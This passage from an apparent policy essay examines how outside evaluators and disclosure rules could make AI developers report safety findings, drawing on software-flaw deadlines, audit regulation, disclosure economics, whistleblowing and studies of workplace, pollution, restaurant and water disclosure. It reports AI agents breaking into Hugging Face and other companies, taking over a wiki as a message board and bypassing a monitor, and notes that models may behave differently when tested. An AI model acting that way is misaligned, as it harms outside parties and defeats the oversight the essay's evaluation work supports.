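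Disputes follow a similar path. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the same committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. Committee members have less reason than a product manager to protect a launch date, so the procedure may well resolve ordinary disagreements. But OpenAI or its parent foundation decides at each stage, with no outside arbitrator. If the committee sides with the company, Transluce can only tell the public that it was refused.

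Apollo Research has the same last resort, a right it calls "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo's public complaint about access in early December showed that an evaluator can pressure a developer before having findings to publish. An evaluator cannot do this often, because each complaint makes the next contract harder to get.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

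People in software security have had a similar argument for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can tell the maker privately, but the maker may do nothing, since customers don't know about the problem and a repair costs money. If the researcher publishes at once, attackers can use the flaw before a repair exists. Researchers usually compromise by telling the maker first and setting a date for publication.

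Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, has given software makers 90 days to fix the flaws it reports since 2014. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, though it allows up to 14 extra days when a fix is about to come out. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

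Google added the grace period in February 2015 after a dispute with Microsoft, but kept the deadline. The month before, Google had published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk for the sake of a rule. The deadline is useful because software makers cannot negotiate it case by case, but for the same reason it can occasionally hurt users.

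There is good evidence that publication makes companies repair flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied flaws recorded by the security site SecurityFocus and by CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports between researchers and software makers. At any given moment, makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair for an unrepaired flaw if it was already public. They also responded faster to more severe flaws. The published flaws were not chosen at random, so other features of those flaws could explain some of the difference, but the researchers got consistent results from a second set of data.

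Ryan Schoen of Google's Project Zero reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) that software makers had repaired 351 of the 376 flaws the team reported under its 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. These figures have no comparison group, and makers may have become faster for reasons other than the deadline. They do at least show that most makers can meet a fixed deadline.

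In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw about a week after reporting it to the maker. The announcement includes the maker, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Attackers learn very little from this, but everyone knows that a flaw has been found and when to expect the details. An AI evaluator could address silent exits in the same way, by announcing each assessment when it begins and giving a date for the report.

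The rule would suit some AI findings better than others. A trick that gets past a chatbot's filters resembles a software flaw, because the developer can usually block it within weeks and publication then does little harm. A method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon may stay dangerous much longer, especially if other companies' models have the same weakness or people have already downloaded the model's weights. In that case, the evaluator could report at the deadline that the weakness exists and that the developer has not fixed it, but withhold the method.

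### Twelve months to fix an audit firm

The American board that has supervised auditors since the Enron scandal uses publication as a threat. When it inspects an audit firm, it publishes its findings about particular audits in which the firm did too little work, without naming the clients. But under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its criticism of the firm's quality controls, such as how the firm supervises its staff and checks their work, stays private if the firm addresses it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise the board publishes it.

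A firm can therefore protect its reputation by fixing the problem, and it has less reason to fight over every sentence of the report. But clients and investors may rely on a firm for a year without knowing that the board considers its controls defective, and they will never find out if the firm then fixes them.

In practice the wait can be much longer than a year. The board completed its report on a 2007 inspection of Deloitte in May 2008 but didn't publish its criticism of the firm's quality controls until October 2011. It had never before published such criticism of one of the four largest firms. The board has to judge whether a firm's remedies are good enough, and a firm that disagrees can ask the financial markets regulator to review the decision. An AI developer could release several generations of models during a delay as long as Deloitte's.

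The threat of publication seems to give audit firms some incentive to improve their controls. Albert Nagy (2014) found in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* that firms lost market share after the board published such criticism, though this does not show how many firms improved their controls because of the threat.

The board's method would suit faults in how an AI developer works, such as the setting that let an agent bypass one of Anthropic's monitors. An evaluator could report the fault privately, check the repair itself, and publish if the developer had not fixed the fault within, say, three months. The method would work poorly for a finding that customers need immediately, or for one that a developer cannot repair, such as evidence that it misled the public about an earlier test.

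Google and the audit board can both publish without the consent of the company concerned, because Google's Project Zero mostly studies software that anyone can obtain and the board has statutory authority. An evaluator inside an AI developer sees the evidence only with the developer's agreement, so it would have to get any deadline into the contract before starting work. The deadline could also apply to redactions. Much of what would have helped Anthropic's competitors in November 2026 will probably be of little use to them in two years, and METR could then publish it if the contract allowed. Transluce doesn't mention a date when OpenAI's redactions will expire.

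## Why developers conceal, and what reduces it

Evaluators bargain over deadlines and redactions because a developer may prefer that a finding never comes out. In the AI market, a developer can gain by hiding bad news about its product. Economists have shown that in some other markets a company gains nothing by doing so, even if no law requires disclosure.

### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached this result separately. Suppose that five developers each know how safe their own model is. If customers knew too, they would pay 100 for the safest model and 80, 60, 40 and 20 for the others. Each developer can prove at no cost how safe its model is, but cannot lie about it.

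If all five stay silent, customers will pay only the average, 60, so the developers at 100 and 80 do better by publishing. Customers now know that the silent models are worth 60, 40 or 20, so they offer 40, and the developer at 60 publishes too. The remaining two models are worth 30 on average, so the developer at 40 publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but customers will know that its model is worth 20.

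The argument fails if developers can lie, because customers would then discount every claim and a safe developer would gain little by publishing. An auditor can confirm that a claim is true, which gives safer developers evidence to show customers and makes the others' silence more conspicuous.

### When silence is safe

Customers also have to know that a silent developer has information to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed what happens if they don't. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of five safety levels, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The others don't know how safe their models are and cannot prove that they haven't tested. Customers know these proportions, but not which developers have tested.

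The developers whose tested models are worth 100, 80 and 60 publish their results. Those with models worth 40 and 20 don't, and the other five have nothing to report. The seven models without published results are worth about 51 on average, so the developer whose model is worth 40 gets 11 more by not publishing. Readers were in the same position as these customers when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results.

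Customers may also fail to infer that silence is bad news. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The first players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, and the second players guessed too high when they heard nothing. The second players became more sceptical once they had regular feedback on their guesses. People who use AI models get hardly any such feedback, since a model can work well for months without showing them a dangerous ability that its developer found and did not report.

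Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous ability only after seeing evidence of it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, and the competitor may respond by investing sooner. This hurts advanced laboratories most, so in the model they withhold warnings more often. The result is mathematical and does not measure how real companies behave, but it matches the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions in November. It also means that outsiders cannot assume a silent company is hiding a fault, since the company may be hiding how far ahead it is.

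### Not looking

Developers also decide whether to gather information, a choice the discussion so far has left out. A rule that forces them to publish what they know can make them prefer not to find out.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) explains how mandatory disclosure can discourage testing. Suppose a seller can test its product for free. If publication is voluntary, buyers do not believe a seller who claims not to have tested, because a seller with a bad result would claim the same. The seller therefore tests and publishes. If the law makes sellers publish any result they have, and buyers expect sellers to obey, buyers will believe a seller who claims not to have tested, so the seller can skip the test without arousing suspicion.

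In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) weighed two effects of compulsory disclosure. Consumers are better off if companies have to disclose the information they already have. But companies gather less information if they can't keep quiet about unfavourable results. The second effect can outweigh the first, so compulsory disclosure can leave society worse off.

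Suppose a test costs a developer 1 and finds a hazard with probability 0.2. Fixing the hazard costs 5 and avoids a loss of 20, so finding it is worth 15. If the developer has to publish what it finds, publishing the hazard costs it a further R in lost customers, lawsuits and official inquiries. Its expected gain from testing is then 0.2(15 − R) − 1.

| Situation | Expected gain from testing |
|---|---|
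| The developer can fix the hazard quietly (R = 0) | 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2 |
| It must publish, at a cost of 12 | 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4 |
| It must publish at 12, but an outsider would otherwise expose the hazard one time in six | 0.2 × (3 + 2) − 1 = 0 |
| The same, but the outsider would expose it half the time | 0.2 × (3 + 6) − 1 = 0.8 |

With no duty to publish, the developer tests and removes the hazard, but the public never hears of it. If the developer has to publish what it finds and publication costs it more than 10, it doesn't test, so the hazard stays in the product and nobody knows about it.

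Outside scrutiny can restore the incentive to test. If an outsider would otherwise find and publish the hazard with probability *a*, at the same cost R to the developer, then not testing avoids only part of that cost. The gain from testing becomes 0.2(15 − R + *a*R) − 1. At R = 12, this is positive once *a* exceeds one sixth, so even an outsider who would probably miss the hazard can give the developer enough reason to test.

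This calculation assumes that the outsider finds the hazard too late to prevent the loss. If the outsider finds it early enough for the developer to fix it, the developer can save the cost of a test and wait for the outsider's findings. In that case, at R = 12, the developer's own testing is never worth its cost, however good the outsider is. A reliable auditor could therefore lead a developer to test less, unless a hazard costs the developer more when the auditor finds it than when the developer reports it first.

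The example also assumes that the developer bears the whole loss. If 12 of the 20 fell on other people, the developer would gain only 3 from finding the hazard and would not test even if it could keep the result secret. A company that had to compensate everyone it harmed would have a stronger reason to look. Polinsky and Shavell found that under strict liability, where a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, making disclosure compulsory makes no difference. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to avoid a risky product, so the company loses nothing by telling them about the risk.

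Senator Josh Hawley suggested something similar for AI at a hearing in September 2026: "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Such liability works only up to what a company can pay, and some of the harms people fear from AI would far exceed that.

### The incentive in AI

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the same danger in AI laws. If a company has to report only what it learns in a risk assessment, and the law does not say what an assessment must include, the company has a reason to do a weak one or none. Arnold and Llerena also note that evaluators such as METR favour reports at regular intervals, because companies that must report before each launch may rush the assessment.

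*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) covers the models that companies use in-house. Developers may be reluctant to disclose the results of attacks on their own safeguards if those results reveal weaknesses. The paper still argues that finding worrying uses of a model is ultimately in a developer's interest, because the developer can act before they lead to a serious incident or to enforcement. In the example above, this benefit is the 15 that a developer gains by finding the hazard. It is a good reason to test, but it can be smaller than what the developer loses by publishing the result.

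These arguments are about incentives and do not show that any AI developer has skipped a test to avoid publishing the result. This would be hard to prove, since a company can always say it lacked time or that another test mattered more.

Events in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence on the other side. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. According to an article on the website of Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's office, it found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. Anthropic must have expected that anything it found would be embarrassing, but it looked anyway and published what it found. Its staff may simply have wanted to know. They could also reasonably have thought that other victims would be checking their records after the Hugging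 Face attack and might find the incidents first.

### What disclosure cost the companies

OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not tell the public whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws on incident reporting required OpenAI to say so. In an opinion article that August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that the public knew about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies had chosen to tell it. That is an overstatement for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already detected and disclosed the attack.

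Within days, members of Congress proposed bills for compulsory audits and a "kill switch", according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. On the day Anthropic disclosed its incidents, Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings and for a law that would let the government restrict dangerous models. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she wrote, according to CFO Dive. Both companies had announced the month before that they had filed confidentially to go public, so they were disclosing serious failures just as they needed to impress investors.

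IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in September Hawley told Altman a Senate subcommittee would investigate the attack, and asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought no damages, only a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI replied that the suit was "completely without merit", according to Liu. Altman declined an invitation to testify at the subcommittee's hearing the next day.

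Some of this would have happened however the facts came out, because the attack was serious and legislators had good reason to ask about it. To measure how much disclosure itself hurts a company, we would have to know what happens to one that hides a similar incident. One possible comparison is the case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public in early September. If that is right, OpenAI avoided questions about the wiki during the weeks when Congress was asking about Hugging Face.

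Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Legislators could reduce this penalty and still hold inquiries. If a committee sent the same questions to every frontier developer after an incident, the first company to disclose information would not be the only one that had to answer.

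### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's employees often know about a problem before outsiders do, and their employer can make it riskier for them to disclose it. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Korbak, its contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

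OpenAI told the press that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

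Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had read an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

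OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what each person had done. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

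Outsiders cannot settle this. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss why they fired someone, and a company that gives evaluators access to its secrets has to be able to punish people who mishandle them. The three people who were fired have an interest in their own version of events. Wang's account, if complete, has little to do with outside evaluators, while Korbak's has a great deal to do with them. OpenAI has not publicly explained which of Korbak's communications broke which rule.

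Whoever is right, other employees have learned that the technical contact for an outside investigation lost his job, reportedly over how he handled that role. A cautious colleague who doesn't know where he crossed the line will tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators, even without discussing the three cases. The letter raised the concern that OpenAI would end its work with METR. OpenAI did not, but the pilots it announced in November limit which employees Apollo Research may talk to.

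### Gaming the test

Volkswagen let its cars be tested but rigged the tests. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. The pollution controls worked fully during the test but not on the road. In a notice in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. The notice covered almost half a million cars, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million worldwide contained the software.

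The official test followed a published routine in a laboratory, so Volkswagen's engineers knew what to look for. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The researchers published their results in May 2014. Despite this evidence, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted the truth only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel cars without an explanation.

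An AI developer could similarly rig an evaluation by training a model on known test questions, or by giving evaluators a better-behaved version than the one its staff use. A model can also behave differently under test without any special software, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Evaluators can make rigging harder by keeping their tests secret, varying them, and checking that the model they receive is the one in use. The closest equivalent to testing a car on the road is examining records of real use, which evaluators need the developer's permission to see.

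### Duties to test

The most direct way to counter deliberate ignorance is to require companies to assess their models. Arnold and Llerena want any duty to report on unreleased models to come with minimum requirements for the assessment behind the report. A company then couldn't escape its duty to report by neglecting the assessment.

Requiring a test is easier than requiring a good one. In the worked example, suppose the law requires a test of any kind and publication costs 12. The thorough test leaves the developer 0.4 worse off on average. A cursory test that costs 0.1 and finds one hazard in twenty leaves the developer only 0.07 worse off. The developer will choose the cursory test and truthfully report that it found nothing. Regulators therefore have to specify how thoroughly developers must test, which is difficult when testing methods change every few months.

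If an outside evaluator runs the test, the developer no longer decides how thoroughly to look for problems. The developer may still decide what the evaluator can see, so a duty to test needs to include a duty to give the evaluator access.

### Lower penalties for self-reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies companies and people who know they have broken a rule. Suppose the authorities catch one offender in ten and fine those they catch 1,000. An offender who stays silent then pays 100 on average. If the fine for confessing is slightly less than 100, offenders do better by confessing. The rule still deters offences about as well as before, because offenders expect to pay almost the same amount. The authorities also save the cost of investigating people who come forward.

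The same discount can encourage testing. In the earlier example, the developer would lose 12 if someone else exposed its hazard. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, a developer that doesn't test expects to lose 1.2 when the hazard exists. If a developer that finds and reports the hazard also loses 1.2, publication no longer affects its decision whether to test, and the gain from testing returns to 2.

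American environmental law already works partly this way. Under a 1995 policy, the Environmental Protection Agency can drop the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Smaller fines therefore seem to work best when a company also has reason to think it will be caught. AI developers have less reason to think so, since few outsiders can see their internal systems.

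Regulators also control only some of the consequences of disclosure. They can reduce a fine, but they can't stop customers leaving or a senator calling a hearing. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested protecting AI developers from liability so that they would report risks early. This could spare developers some lawsuits. But it would be safer to reduce only the punishment, because if the protection also covered compensation to victims, a company could report a hazard and leave others to pay for the damage, which would weaken its reason to prevent the harm.

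Paying companies to report has another drawback when developers are racing each other. In Ding's model, the payments produce more warnings but also make each warning more likely to cause a rival to speed up.

### Protection for employees

A hidden hazard is more likely to come out if employees can report it safely, and this chance is *a* in the worked example. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than the financial markets regulator or the companies' auditors did. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed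 a much larger proportion of cases.

AI companies could offer some protection without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they promise not to retaliate against researchers who find vulnerabilities, and publish a channel for reporting a wide range of harms. The promise would not cover people who misuse or take sensitive information, and someone could judge afterwards whether a researcher had kept to the conditions. OpenAI and its former employees disagree on that question, so it matters who the judge is. If the company were the judge, the promise would have done little for Korbak. An outside arbitrator could have heard the evidence in private and announced only whether the company had broken its promise.

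Whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct. Much of what worries safety staff is legal, such as releasing a model after a week of testing instead of a month, so protection for AI employees has to also cover reports of serious risks.

### Confidential reporting

Companies and employees may say more if the public does not hear it. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. NASA runs the scheme because people were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA publishes warnings and a database of the reports, so the public learns what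 went wrong but not who was involved.

The American nuclear industry keeps more from the public. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant and grades it. The chief executives see one another's grades, but the public does not. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. A campaign group asked the government's nuclear regulator for the institute's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them secret. Plants became much more reliable after 1979, but government regulation also became stricter, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the private inspections.

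Charnock and colleagues consider similar secrecy for outside assessments of AI. A developer may be more willing to give access to an evaluator that publishes nothing, because the legal and reputational risk is lower. The developer could also announce that a review took place but keep the results private. That would reassure readers only a little, because a company with a terrible review could make the same announcement.

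One way the nuclear model fits AI poorly is that AI developers compete for the same customers. American reactor operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share their failures without helping a competitor. They also all feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power, and AI developers have a similar fear about AI. In Ding's model, adding a narrower confidential channel to public warnings can make rivals much less likely to speed up in response to them. A body that withheld each developer's reports from the others, as NASA withholds pilots' names from the aviation regulator, would suit that purpose better than a club of chief executives.

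Anonymity is also harder to preserve with so few developers. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that the government learns about problems without punishing whoever found them. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone reading that an unnamed frontier developer's agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company would have only a handful of developers to suspect.

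Under confidential reporting, customers cannot avoid the company with the worst record, voters cannot tell whether officials acted on what they knew, and outside experts cannot check the official account. Arnold and Llerena point out that academics, critics and employees of rival companies were able to ask many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack only because the basic facts were public.

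Aviation limits this loss by treating accidents differently from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, even if the airline objects. Under a similar division in AI, findings about the attacks on Hugging Face and on the three companies whose systems Claude models entered would be made public, because outsiders were harmed or at risk. A developer could confidentially report a gap in its monitoring if it found and closed the gap before any agent used it.

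## What publication did in industry and health care

Other industries have published findings about safety and quality for decades, and economists have measured what companies, hospitals and water suppliers did next.

A published finding can change a company's conduct in several ways. Customers may go elsewhere. Investors may sell their shares if they expect fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Staff may quit, ask for higher pay or press for the problem to be fixed. Regulators may open an inquiry, and victims may sue. Other companies may fix the same fault because they fear being exposed next. Managers may learn of a problem from the report, or start to take a known one seriously.

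Some of these routes don't need publicity. A regulator can act on a confidential report, and managers can learn from one that nobody else reads. But customers, investors and rival companies can respond only to what they have heard about. An improvement after publication is therefore evidence for audit-and-publish only if publicity helped cause it.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence on how publication affects staff and rival companies comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 per cent of workplaces a year. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications.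 OSHA's director at the time called the policy "regulation by shaming".

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) compared workplaces whose fines fell just above the cut-off with those just below it, because workplaces with large fines differ from others in many ways. OSHA had not announced the cut-off, so companies could not aim for a fine slightly under it, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines just below it. The regional offices applied the rule unevenly, so a fine just above the cut-off made a press release only about 26 percentage points more likely.

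Johnson then counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, which no press release had named. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit near workplaces just above the cut-off. Since the cut-off changed whether OSHA issued a press release in only about a quarter of cases, Johnson divided 0.45 by 0.26 to estimate the effect of one press release. The result was about 1.7 fewer violations per visit, a 73 per cent drop from the average of 2.4 near workplaces below the cut-off. Serious accidents also became rarer.

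The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, and workplaces in other sectors did not improve even if they were close by. Johnson argues that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, and that employers make changes in advance to avoid this. The neighbours reduced other violations at least as much as those in the press release, which suggests that managers were not simply afraid of an OSHA crackdown on the publicised violations. A more general fear of inspection is harder to rule out, because strong unions may also be quicker to call in an inspector.

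The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Dividing by 0.26 nearly quadruples any error in the original difference. For areas with strong unions, the method gives 3.9 fewer violations per inspection, which is more than the comparison group's average. The online appendix to the published version reports a difference of 0.43 before the division, with a standard error of 0.25, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

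The study's best-known figure is also its least certain, because it depends heavily on how far the news is assumed to travel. Johnson (2020), the published version, equates one press release with 210 inspections. The 2017 version put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres, while Johnson's slides from 2022 extend the effect to 50 kilometres.

If the result holds for AI, evaluators too small to examine every developer could still influence the ones they never visit. There are few frontier developers and they follow news about one another closely, so they would certainly hear about published findings. It is less clear whether their staff could use those findings as unionised workers did. Skilled AI researchers can easily find another job, which gives them bargaining power, but most have no union to protect them if they speak up.

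### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, American manufacturing plants that release more than a set amount of any listed toxic chemical have had to report how much they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, the first record of its kind.

Investors took notice when the agency released the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day, relative to what movements in the wider market would have predicted. Because all the companies' figures came out together, other news that hurt polluting industries that day could account for part of the fall. Hamilton also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. A later study, *News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information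 Disclosure*, found that bad environmental news reduced a company's share value by 1.2 per cent on average.

A fall in the share price shows that investors expected the news to cost the company money, not that the company's plants became cleaner. The agency says that reported releases fell by about 43 per cent in the inventory's first eleven years, and supporters of disclosure often cite this as proof that it works. But plants supply their own figures and can estimate them instead of measuring, so a plant can report less pollution just by changing how it estimates. It can also switch to a chemical not on the list, which may be better or worse for the neighbours.

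Even real reductions may have had a cause other than disclosure. All the plants started reporting at the same time and nobody had recorded their earlier releases, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* used differences between states to examine whether disclosure caused the reductions at oil refineries. It raised the possibility that some were a by-product of ordinary limits on other pollutants, since equipment that captures one pollutant often captures others.

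Comparing plants with different levels of press coverage is one way to make up for the missing comparison group. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions and tended to emit less. This suggests that publishing emissions figures has more effect when the press reports them. However, places with many newspapers also differ from other places in ways that could affect how plants behave.

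The inventory did inform people who lived near the plants. Nicholas Sanders studied house prices and found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the government added new data. Such information can benefit people even if the polluter does nothing. Users of an AI model could similarly benefit from learning that it is unreliable at a certain task.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to have restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as letter grades in their windows. Restaurants had been inspected before, but diners had not seen the results.

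*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. A restaurant's revenue had not varied with its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than those with a B. Inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California, and they concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

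The county could not force its 88 incorporated cities to make display compulsory, and some took months to do so. Until then, their restaurants got a card but did not have to display it. Hygiene improved there almost as much as in cities with compulsory display. The economic argument about silence predicts this, since diners should suspect a restaurant that hides its card. But the restaurants may also have improved because they expected their city to make display compulsory soon.

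Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials often cited the fall in illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the evidence does not support crediting the grades for that fall. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues used earlier records and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California just before then. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading rules.

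| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grade cards from January 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grade cards) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of southern California and found a similar "effect" of grade cards, even though most of those counties had never introduced them. With a better comparison group, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

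Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Restaurant chains might have spread better practice. But this would require the neighbours to have improved as much as Los Angeles, and the egg outbreak explains the same pattern more simply.

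Grade cards may still prevent illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues reported that sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. However, the hospital data were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without that evidence, lenient inspectors could again explain the higher scores, and the Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

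The evidence that customers respond is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review website Yelp showed hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy by a further 9 per cent, and those restaurants became less likely to receive a second warning. The warning was based on the same inspections as the score, but customers could understand it at a glance.

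### Drinking-water reports

Most Americans cannot choose who supplies their tap water, so a water supplier loses few customers over a bad report. But since 1998, community water systems have had to report any violations of drinking-water standards to their customers each year. Systems with up to 500 customers need only provide the report on request. Larger ones have to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more have to mail it.

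Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail their reports had 30 to 44 per cent fewer violations as a result. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, studied national data on 46,900 systems from 1990 to 2001. They matched systems above each size threshold with similar ones below it and compared how violations changed after 1998. Having to publish reduced violations of health standards by about 33 per cent for at least four years. They could not confidently detect much additional effect from mailing the report or putting it online.

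Baker and colleagues think the improvement most likely came from managers learning how to prevent violations and changing their procedures. Political pressure from customers does not seem to explain it, since the improvement didn't vary with customers' income, education or voting habits. The managers already knew about the violations, because they had been reporting them to the government for years, but they seem to have paid more attention when the public would read about them. If so, publication can improve conduct even when readers do nothing, and a confidential report to a regulator may not have the same effect.

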